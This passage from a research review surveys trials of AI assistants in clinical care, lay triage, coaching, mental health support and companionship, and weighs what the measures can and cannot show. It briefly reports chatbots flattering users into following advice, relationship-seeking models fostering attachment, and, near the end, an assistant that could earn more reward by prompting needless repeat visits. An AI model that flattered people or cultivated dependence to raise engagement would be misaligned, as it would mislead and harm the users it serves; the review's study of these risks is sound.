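Two weeks was also too short to show some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but an alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Without the alert, the cold would probably have cleared up and a call on day 14 would have recorded no failure.

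Longer follow-up can reveal a benefit only if clinicians did something differently. They apparently didn't for high blood pressure, since officers with AI neither diagnosed nor treated more of it. Following those patients for five years would be unlikely to show fewer strokes.

The definition of failure may also have counted some good care as failure. A patient who followed sound advice to come back if a fever persisted could count as a failure, just like one who returned because the medicine was wrong. In the 2025 study, physicians found that clinicians with AI were less likely to leave out patient education and a follow-up plan. If the same was true in the trial, better advice about when to return could have added to the AI group's failures.

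Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their decision was unjustified in 71.6%.

The 2025 study suggests that this can change. In its first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits. The rate was similar for clinicians without the tool, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in that month, which may have been due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Unresolved alerts dropped to 20% of visits, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 13%. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so a clinic that encouraged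 its use more strongly might see more benefit. Even with the coaching, Korom and colleagues found no clear difference in how patients felt.

The ratings may have exaggerated the improvement in care. Reviewers in both studies only read records and never saw patients. AI Consult checks the same records and prompts clinicians to write more, and in the trial, officers could copy its suggestions into their notes. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it, as a possible reason for the difference.

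Physicians' judgements were also an unreliable standard. Pairs of physicians judging whether a record contained an error had agreement scores between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The trial found little change when it counted actions instead of rating notes. Feverish patients received antibiotics about as often with AI (76%) as without it (79%), and median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the AI's cost of 4 cents, and reviewers in the 2025 study found fewer wrong medicines. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real. Most plausibly, care got slightly better, though by less than the ratings suggest, and most of the patients would have recovered anyway.

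AI alerts can save lives when patients are at higher risk and clinicians act at once. Topol's *when medical ai is lifesaving* describes a randomised trial in which alerts about high-risk patients reduced mortality. The alerts did not come from a language model, and they typically led to a transfer to intensive care.

Stronger language models will give better advice than GPT-4o. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports on a study in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency-room cases, against 55% for physicians. This result also concerns clinical decisions, not patients' health. David Reich of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, quoted in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), says the open question is how to bring such models into clinical work so that they improve care. Most red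 alerts in the Kenyan trial were already sound, so a better model alone would not have stopped clinicians from disregarding them.

### When members of the public use the chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope with a chatbot's medical advice when they have no clinician to interpret it. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache during a night out. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

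The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. In another test, they replaced the participants with simulated users, language models instructed to play the patient and consult the chatbot.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
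| Simulated users with these models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group. The control group was better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success.

Much of the models' knowledge did not reach users. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never supplied the rest. People also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and the conditions that people finally listed were hardly more accurate.

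Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The simulated users were too successful and too consistent. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success. Training methods that rely on simulated users, such as those of Wu and colleagues and Liévin and colleagues, may have the same problem, although newer simulations may be more realistic.

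Bean and colleagues measured participants' decisions, not their health, and the participants weren't ill. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it less well. The data were collected between August and October 2024, with models that are now far behind the best.

Most evidence on newer systems comes from tests without human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. Ranji adds that its advice was more accurate when the case included vital signs or laboratory results (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

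OpenAI replied that people normally use the product to ask follow-up questions and add context, not to get a single response, according to the Advisory Board (2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also attributes part of the failure to the test's format. The objection is reasonable, but Bean and colleagues' participants could send as many messages as they liked and still did worse than the models did when given the whole case. A longer conversation helps only if the chatbot asks for the missing information and the person understands its answers.

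A much larger trial in China, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 participants and ended in July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, it compared people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine. Its results do not appear to be public yet.

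## Changes in behaviour and wellbeing after AI advice

The people in Bean and colleagues' experiment only had to say what they would do if they were ill. Other researchers have followed people for weeks or months after they talked to a chatbot about their own lives, and asked whether they had acted on the advice and how they felt.

These studies measure four things that are easy to confuse: whether people like the advice, intend to follow it, actually follow it, and end up better off. Suppose a chatbot suggests that the 52-year-old with high blood pressure take readings for a week. They might give the answer five stars without planning to follow it, or plan to start on Monday and forget. They might also take every reading and be no healthier, because they never show the readings to a doctor or their blood pressure turns out to be normal at home. A survey right after the conversation can measure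 liking and intention, but researchers have to contact the person again to measure the other two.

### A trial of everyday advice

The largest trial to measure all four comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it and was then randomly assigned to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

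Eight of the versions gave advice on the chosen topic, one for each combination of three settings that could be on or off: instructions to stress safety, instructions to give specific and actionable advice, and access to the person's background and questionnaire answers. In the ninth version, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest instead. Participants filled in wellbeing questionnaires before the chat, straight after it and two to three weeks later, when about 95% came back.

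The team also needed to stop the model from giving dangerous advice during the trial. Clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors wrote rubrics and rated thousands of sample answers from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The researchers used these ratings to train a small autograder, which checked every message before the participant saw it. GPT-4o then had to rewrite any flagged message. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one of these.

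That rate is reassuring, but it excludes any harmful messages the autograder missed. The autograder had correctly classified 96% of test examples as safe or harmful, but the professionals often disagreed about how harmful an answer was. The team dropped the examples with the most disagreement, so the test was probably easier than real conversations.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it. Among those who had talked about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed advice that an autograder had rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

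Whether people said straight after the chat that they meant to follow the advice predicted fairly well whether they later reported doing so. Once the analysis included intention, how valuable, concrete or safe they had found the advice made no clear difference. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. In an exploratory analysis, they also followed more advice from conversations in which the model flattered them, although few clinicians would reward flattery in a rubric.

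Rubrics often reward specific, actionable advice. Telling GPT-4o to give such advice slightly increased the number of suggestions in its conversations, but had no clear effect on how many people followed them. Of the three settings, only access to personal information had a clear effect, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. A grader that sees only the conversation would not detect this increase.

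People who received personal advice were no better off. The team combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, sleep and physical symptoms, into one wellbeing score. Straight after the chat, this score was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group, perhaps because talking about a hobby is more pleasant than talking about a problem. By the follow-up it was only 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Any benefit the trial missed was therefore smaller than the brief dip after the chat. About 6 to 8% of people in every group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the advice doesn't seem to have harmed a minority either.

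Personalisation helped a little here too. At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had their personal information scored 0.05 higher than those whose chatbot did not, but this only brought them level with the hobby group.

Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, and the same was true of those given advice about hobbies. The difference may not be due to the advice itself, because people who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to give the answers they think researchers want.

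The trial tested only one conversation with one older model, GPT-4o. Nobody checked whether participants had done what they reported. They came from the general population, so many had little room to feel better. Because the control group also talked to a friendly chatbot, the trial can't show how either group would have fared without one. General wellbeing is also a poor measure of some good advice. If a chatbot suggests that someone measure their blood pressure for a week and they do, they may be safer ten years later, but they have no reason to feel happier within three weeks.

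### A diet coach with better messages

Diet gives a more direct measure of behaviour because people can record what they eat each day. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, started with a chatbot that read users' food diaries and reported on their calories and nutrients in prewritten sentences. They then added two features based on a small language model, Llama 3 8B. One reworded the prewritten sentences to vary them, and the other offered counselling to people who described a difficulty, such as eating under stress.

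Before the trial, 20 people compared the chatbot's original messages with versions reworded by a language model. They preferred the reworded version for about 65% of the messages and found it more natural for 72%. On this kind of test, the language model had improved the chatbot.

The trial lasted seven weeks, and 81 people completed it. Of these, 26 used the original chatbot, 27 had the reworded messages, and 28 had both the rewording and the counselling. The full version did best on calories, but its advantage could easily be due to chance. Its users' average distance from their daily calorie target fell from 26.7% to 23.4%, compared with 22.0% to 21.3% for the original chatbot. The researchers made 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, and only one, for carbohydrates, was statistically significant. With that many comparisons, about one should pass the usual threshold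 even if the features do nothing.

Mood did not differ significantly between the groups. The counselling was meant to give emotional support, but mood improved most among people who had only the rewording, and even that improvement was not significant. Use of the chatbot fell by half or more in every group, from 23–28 messages in the first week to 10–13 in the last. People with the counselling feature used the chatbot on more days than those with the original version, but the chatbot also invited them to a counselling session every Friday.

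Groups of fewer than 30 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a stronger model might have done better. The counselling also had an obvious weakness, since it did not take the person's food diary into account. Some participants found its advice generic. One objected to a message that presented snacking as a way to fuel the body, which might encourage the habit the person wanted to change. The 20 raters had judged whether single messages read well, and could not know whether the messages would help anyone eat differently.

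### Coaching that changed beliefs more than activity

Two studies of exercise coaching looked more closely at what happens between receiving advice and acting on it. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a phone app with goals, weekly plans, activity tracking and reminders. They randomly assigned 54 people to use either this app or a version with an added language-model coach, which discussed their plans with them and personalised the rest of the app.

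After four weeks, people with the coach believed more strongly that their activity was good for them, enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. They had also spent more than five times as long in the app. But data from their wearable devices showed no advantage in physical activity. Activity rose in both groups, and the number of people who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled.

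Jörke and colleagues suggest that the changes in attitude may help people stay active in the long run. Theories of behaviour change support this idea, but four weeks is too short to test it. The study was also too small and exploratory to establish whether the coach affects activity. Because everyone had some version of the app, the rise in both groups may be partly due to the app, to wearing a tracker or to the kind of person who joins an exercise study.

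Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, tried to isolate the effect of empathy, a quality people often praise in chatbots. They made three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach based on GPT-4o. They instructed the first not to show empathy and left the second at the model's default level of empathy. The third detected cues such as self-criticism and responded to them in the ways health professionals do. Participants switched versions every week for six weeks, using each version twice.

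Participants found it hard to tell the versions apart. The one without empathy had the highest average ratings for usefulness (4.06 out of 5, against 3.87 for the most empathetic) and for intention to follow its advice (4.36 against 4.23), though these differences were not statistically significant. Over time, however, intention developed more favourably with the most empathetic version, which a single rating after the first conversation would not have shown. The difference in trend was 0.011 points a day, or almost half a point over six weeks.

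Average daily steps followed yet another pattern, with 4,741 for the chatbot without empathy, 5,217 for the standard version and 4,885 for the most empathetic one. Again, the differences were not significant. Across all versions, people reported walking more as the study went on, although their intention to follow the chatbot's advice fell slightly. If both trends are real, participants became more active for reasons that had little to do with how convincing they found the latest advice.

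Most of these findings are uncertain. The analysis covers only 13 of the 33 people who started, and those who stay in a six-week study are likely to be unusually motivated. They also reported their own step counts. The study is more useful as a warning against judging a coach by its ratings, because usefulness, intention and steps were each highest for a different version or changed in a different direction.

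### A six-month trial in Mexico

The strongest evidence of lasting benefit comes from *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026). The paper studies Mindsurf, a mental health app based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of the things that improve their mood. The app has a mood diary, guided exercises, self-assessments and an AI chatbot that talks with users and directs them to suitable exercises.

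The trial enrolled 1,964 Mexican women aged 18 to 50 with at least mild psychological distress and without high household incomes. Half got the app free immediately, and the others waited six months. The researchers surveyed both groups after one, two and six months, and 82% were still responding at six months.

Averaged over the three surveys, the women with the app scored 0.29 standard deviations better on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing. That improvement would move an average woman in the waiting group ahead of about 11% of that group. Half of the women with the app had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 62% of those without. Severe depression and severe anxiety were also less common among the women with the app, which is some evidence against the fear that such a chatbot helps most people while making a few much worse. The effect was more than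 twice as large as economists and mental health experts had predicted.

Women with the app also slept about ten minutes longer a night, exercised slightly more often and missed 0.08 fewer days of work a week, or about two days over six months. They were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month, so the app did not replace human care. Therapy accounted for at most 5% of the improvement in mental health.

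These benefits lasted even though use of the app fell sharply. In the first week 82% of the women who had been offered the app used it, but only 36% did in the eighth week and 10% in the last. Average use over six months was about four hours. To test whether longer use would help more, the researchers randomly chose half of the app group after three months to keep full access, while the rest kept only the mood diary. Those with full access used the app 39% more in total, but their mental health, sleep and behaviour were no better.

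Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned habits early on and no longer needed the app. In support of this, women with the app more often reported practising what it taught, such as breathing exercises, setting boundaries and keeping a sleep routine. Statistically, changes in sleep and behaviour could account for a third to a half of the improvement in mental health. But the experiment did not assign anyone to sleep better, and people who feel less depressed also tend to sleep better, so the habits may partly result from better mental health.

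Nearly all the outcomes are self-reported, and the women knew whether they had the app. The researchers checked whether participants were trying to please them. Telling a random subset the expected result did not increase the measured effect, and the effect was no larger among women more prone to giving socially desirable answers. These checks make it harder to dismiss the result as politeness, but they can't show how much the AI contributed, because the women received the chatbot, the exercises and the diary together.

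### Students and patients

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app for people who are not necessarily unwell. Its chatbot asks how users feel and suggests short activities, many involving other people, such as complimenting someone. For six weeks, 486 students at three American colleges either had the app, with instructions to use it at least twice a week, or carried on without it.

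By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness fell faster and their sense of belonging grew. During the term, mindfulness and a broad measure of psychological wellbeing declined among the other students but held steady among those with the app. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not change significantly.

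Several of the positive results only just reached statistical significance. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares, although the authors without such ties led the recruitment and data collection. The comparison group got nothing new, so some of the benefit may come from taking part in any wellbeing programme. The trial registered as *Longitudinal Well Being Study*, planned for 200 people, should help test this, because its comparison group is to receive mental health resources every week and think about how to apply them.

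People with a diagnosed condition have more room to improve. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) report a trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, in 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The Therabot group received daily prompts to use it for four weeks and could continue without prompts for another four, while the others were on a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks.

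Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms among users of the chatbot, Therabot, fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These figures compare users with themselves at the start of the trial. They overstate the chatbot's effect, because people often join a trial when they feel especially bad and would have improved somewhat anyway. The researchers also describe the gains as similar to those from outpatient therapy, but no group in the trial received it.

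Therabot had human support too. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and the benefits might be smaller, or the risks greater, without supervision.

### Why the results differ

In the Mexican, Flourish and Therabot trials, the comparison group received nothing new. Trials that compare a chatbot with another form of help have been less favourable. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) enrolled 540 American adults with raised symptoms of anxiety or depression. For six weeks, participants had either Limbic Care, an app whose chatbot guides people through CBT exercises, or a digital workbook with the same exercises. People opened the app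 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but symptoms improved about equally in both groups. The team includes staff of Limbic, which makes the app and had hoped for a better result.

Anxiety did fall more among people who chose to use the app's guided therapy sessions. But like the people who followed advice in the UK trial, they selected themselves, and they may have been more determined to get better.

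*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial in which 147 people had a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbots beat no treatment, the therapy chatbot by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither clearly beat no treatment on a second depression scale, on anxiety or on wellbeing, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. Without the ChatGPT comparison, a reader might credit the therapy chatbot's result on the first questionnaire to its special design.

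The table sets the trials with separate groups side by side.

| Trial | Comparison group | Duration | Result relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelucci and colleagues | Waited for the app | 6 months | Better mental health, sleep and daily habits |
| Heinz and colleagues | Waited for the chatbot | 8 weeks | Fewer symptoms |
| Cachia and colleagues | No app | 6 weeks | More positive feelings and belonging, no clear change in depression or anxiety |
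| Kuta and colleagues | No treatment | 3 weeks | Less depression on one of two scales |
| Kuta and colleagues | Ordinary ChatGPT | 3 weeks | No clear difference |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Workbook with the same exercises | 6 weeks | Much more use, similar symptoms |
| Li, Balloccu and colleagues | Same chatbot without a language model | 7 weeks | No consistent difference |
| Jörke and colleagues | Same app without a language model | 4 weeks | More positive beliefs, no advantage in activity |
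| Luettgau and colleagues | Chat about hobbies | One chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | More advice followed, similar wellbeing |

Differences in comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement. A trial against a waiting list tests whether the whole package is better than nothing, while a trial against a workbook tests whether the chatbot adds anything to the exercises. An app can therefore beat a waiting list without beating a workbook. One explanation is that CBT exercises help people whether a chatbot or a workbook delivers them. Another is that waiting lists exaggerate benefits, because people who are waiting may put off other ways of helping themselves, and people with a new app expect to feel better. The checks in the Mexican trial favour the first explanation, at least for that app.

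The amount and kind of help differed too. The women in Mexico spent about four hours with an app that taught them things to practise, and Therabot's users averaged about six hours. Participants in the UK trial had 20 minutes of conversation, which would be unlikely to change anyone's general wellbeing for weeks, even if every answer was excellent.

Results also depend on which outcome is measured, and no single measure is always the most sensitive. Flourish improved positive feelings but not depression. *Effectiveness of Conversational Agents on Patient-Reported Outcomes in Chronic Pain Management*, a review that pooled trials of chatbots for people with chronic pain, found improvements in pain, depression and anxiety but no significant change in wellbeing. Results can differ even between closely related symptoms. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety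 and depression* found an improvement of 0.40 standard deviations in depression across ten pooled trials, but almost no improvement in anxiety across eight.

Such averages also mix different kinds of software. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in young people, found a similar average benefit for depression. The benefit was most reliable for chatbots that choose from prepared replies. For chatbots that generate their own text, as current assistants do, the estimate was too imprecise to establish a benefit. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that earlier reviews often combined different comparison groups and outcomes, which makes their averages hard to interpret.

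Studies disagree on how long benefits last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review of 18 trials in which improvements in depression and anxiety peaked at about eight weeks and were no longer substantial three months after treatment. The Mexican trial, which was much larger than most earlier ones, found otherwise, but it is a single trial of one app among women who had volunteered for digital help.

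Developers can measure use far more easily than changes in behaviour or wellbeing, because their own systems record it. Yet the extra time people spent with Limbic Care and Bloom's coach brought no clear gain in symptoms or activity. In Mexico, the number of returning users would have been a misleading measure of the app's success, because nine in ten women had stopped using it by the last week but the group was still doing better than the women who were waiting.

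## Trust and dependence across many conversations

People may keep returning to an assistant because it has earned their trust, or because they have come to feel they can't cope without it. Usage figures can look the same in both cases.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that an assistant is competent and well-meaning, and their willingness to act on its advice. An assistant is trustworthy if its advice is usually right and it is honest about its mistakes and limits. Reliance is what the person does with the advice. It is well calibrated if they follow the advice when it is good and don't when it is bad.

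Questionnaires about trust measure only what people believe about a model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one that separates performance trust, the belief that a model is capable and dependable, from moral trust, the belief that it has integrity and goodwill. A person can score high on both kinds of trust even if both beliefs are wrong.

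Suppose two people each get 100 pieces of advice from an assistant, and 80 of them are right:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 |
| Person B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 |

Person B's reliance is much better calibrated, but both people follow 80 pieces of advice. A high overall rate, like the three-quarters of people in the UK trial who said they had followed a chatbot's advice, is consistent with either pattern of reliance.

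A grader can tell from the wording of one answer whether an assistant sounds warm, but needs to know what happened in earlier conversations to judge whether it has earned a person's trust. Three invented cases with the 52-year-old show the difference.

In the first, the assistant told the user in May that daily ibuprofen would not affect their blood pressure. In June it admitted that this was wrong and suggested asking a pharmacist about alternatives. A trustworthy adviser would do the same, but a grader who sees only the June conversation can't tell whether the earlier advice was wrong, because an assistant that apologises whenever someone pushes back would write much the same thing after giving good advice.

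In the second case, the person mentioned in March that they have kidney disease. In August they ask how to eat less salt, and the assistant recommends a potassium-based salt substitute, which can be dangerous for people with damaged kidneys. If nobody mentions kidneys in August, a grader who sees only that conversation could give the answer full marks.

In the third case, the assistant tells a person over several months that a headache, a stiff neck and a dizzy spell are each probably nothing to worry about. Each answer may be reasonable, since most such symptoms pass. Tests of single answers can detect an assistant that reassures everyone, as long as they include emergencies. But they can't show how months of correct reassurance affect this person, who may one day have chest pain and consult the assistant before calling an ambulance.

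### What patients wanted from a lasting companion

Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients in China for four weeks as they sought care for conditions ranging from kidney stones to breast cancer. The patients used whichever chatbots they liked, most often Doubao and DeepSeek, and kept a daily diary. Of the 587 diary entries about consultations, 478 involved only chatbots, 80 involved both chatbots and clinicians, and 29 involved only clinicians.

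Many patients wanted help with the parts of care that a short hospital appointment leaves out. A woman with kidney stones said doctors gave her a general direction, and the chatbot turned that into specific things to do each day. Another patient asked a chatbot every day about her recovery from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, and learned which symptoms were normal and which needed attention. All 25 said chatbots gave them emotional support. Several described the chatbot as a friend, partly because they could ask it small or embarrassing questions without feeling that they were wasting a doctor's time.

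Memory was a weak point. One patient with knee pain complained on the third day that the chatbot couldn't remember her question from the day before and often contradicted its earlier advice. Another felt that it repeated the same lines to everyone. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mental health systems, makes the same distinction between models that keep track of one session and models with a lasting memory of the person. Cao and colleagues propose going beyond stored facts to a summary that changes with the patient's condition and worries and, if the patient agrees, includes the clinician's advice. This would give the assistant some of the informational and management continuity that a good medical record gives a doctor.

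Many patients checked the chatbots' answers against their doctor's advice, and some asked several chatbots the same question. When a doctor recommended light and ozone therapy to a woman with vaginitis, a chatbot told her that one seven-day round was enough and that more could cause damage. She decided to stop after one round and raised this with her doctor, who agreed that it was an option.

Such checking is a good sign, but agreement between sources can mislead. Chatbots may share the same errors, and a chatbot may tend to confirm a doctor's diagnosis it has just been given. Cao and colleagues also warn of "misplaced calm", where a gentle, well-organised explanation reassures someone who needs urgent care, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

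The diaries probably overstate how much patients in general use chatbots. The researchers paid $1.50 for each day's entry that described a consultation and nothing for days without one. They also left out ten people whose entries were too short or off topic, and another seven withdrew or lost contact. Those who remained were mostly young, educated women who already used AI, in a country where primary care is still developing and hospital appointments often last only a few minutes.

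### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

The Chinese patients chose their own chatbots, and nobody checked the answers. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more controlled arrangement. Google's AMIE system interviewed patients by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. It then suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician, who received a summary and the transcript. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it.

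A hundred patients completed the conversation between April and November 2025, and the analysis covers the 98 who also attended their appointment. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, according to Brodeur and colleagues. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which describes the version published in *The Lancet*, instead reports five clarifications and one hallucination.

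Patients filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI in general before talking to AMIE, after the conversation and after seeing their clinician. Their attitudes improved significantly after the conversation and stayed at the higher level after the appointment. But the study had no control group, so it can't show that AMIE caused the improvement. Patients had volunteered, were paid $25 (later raised to $50) and knew that a doctor was watching. The doctor also answered their questions and corrected errors straight after the conversation, before they filled in the second questionnaire, which may have reassured them. A control group that answered the same questions after an ordinary intake form and a talk with the doctor would have helped to separate AMIE's effect from the doctor's.

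Answers about AMIE itself were more mixed. Most patients said they would be happy to use it again, but fewer than half felt that it was honest and trustworthy or that it would keep their information confidential. The rest were mostly neutral, with under 10% giving an unfavourable answer to any question. Neutrality seems a sensible response to a system used only once. But since more patients would use AMIE again than said they trusted it, willingness to return is a poor stand-in for trust, even after a single conversation. Real patients also consistently rated their trust in AMIE lower than did the actors who had played patients in earlier tests.

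AMIE's internal confidence in its diagnoses rose as conversations went on, but was not associated with whether the diagnoses were right. Patients never saw these confidence levels, but if they had, trusting AMIE more when it was more confident would not have helped them.

### Studies of dependence

The largest risk of a long-term AI companion may be that people become dependent on it. Most of the evidence comes from general and social chatbots, so it applies only indirectly to health assistants.

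*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

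People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the analysis adjusted for their starting scores. The coefficient was largest for dependence, at 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. However, average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not how long people used it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

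Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating a cause in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal calculations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions. The warmest version's replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and attempts to build a relationship, while the coldest version's replies were formal and distant. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

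In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But attachment grew over the month. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster, though much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Users rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful, and these versions made no discernible difference to emotional or social health.

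Developers who train on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people like a relationship-seeking assistant in the long run. Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the model had access to earlier conversations. People clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most outcomes. This is mildly encouraging for health care, because patients want an assistant that remembers their illness, and developers may be able to provide one that doesn't act like a friend.

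A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people face to face, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. These links were weak. The researchers also measured all three things in the same survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already isolated or unhappy.

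People can become attached to a chatbot without becoming dependent on it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which 89 people used a chatbot socially for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Their attachment rose significantly, but their dependency did not. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey that linked attachment both to higher wellbeing and to a less clear sense of self. Repeated use probably makes some people want a chatbot more without making them better off, but the evidence that it directly harms most users is weak.

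### Why engagement can't be the reward

Developers who want an assistant to provide continuity might reward it when people come back. In the blood-pressure example, that could give the less helpful assistant a higher score. One assistant reviews the 52-year-old's readings on four Sundays. By then a doctor has settled the treatment, so the person has no reason to return in the second month. Another responds to every reading with vague concern, so the person asks about it every morning. At one point per conversation, the first assistant earns 4 points over two months and the second about 60. Rewarding fewer conversations would be no better, because an assistant could earn that reward by discouraging people from returning.

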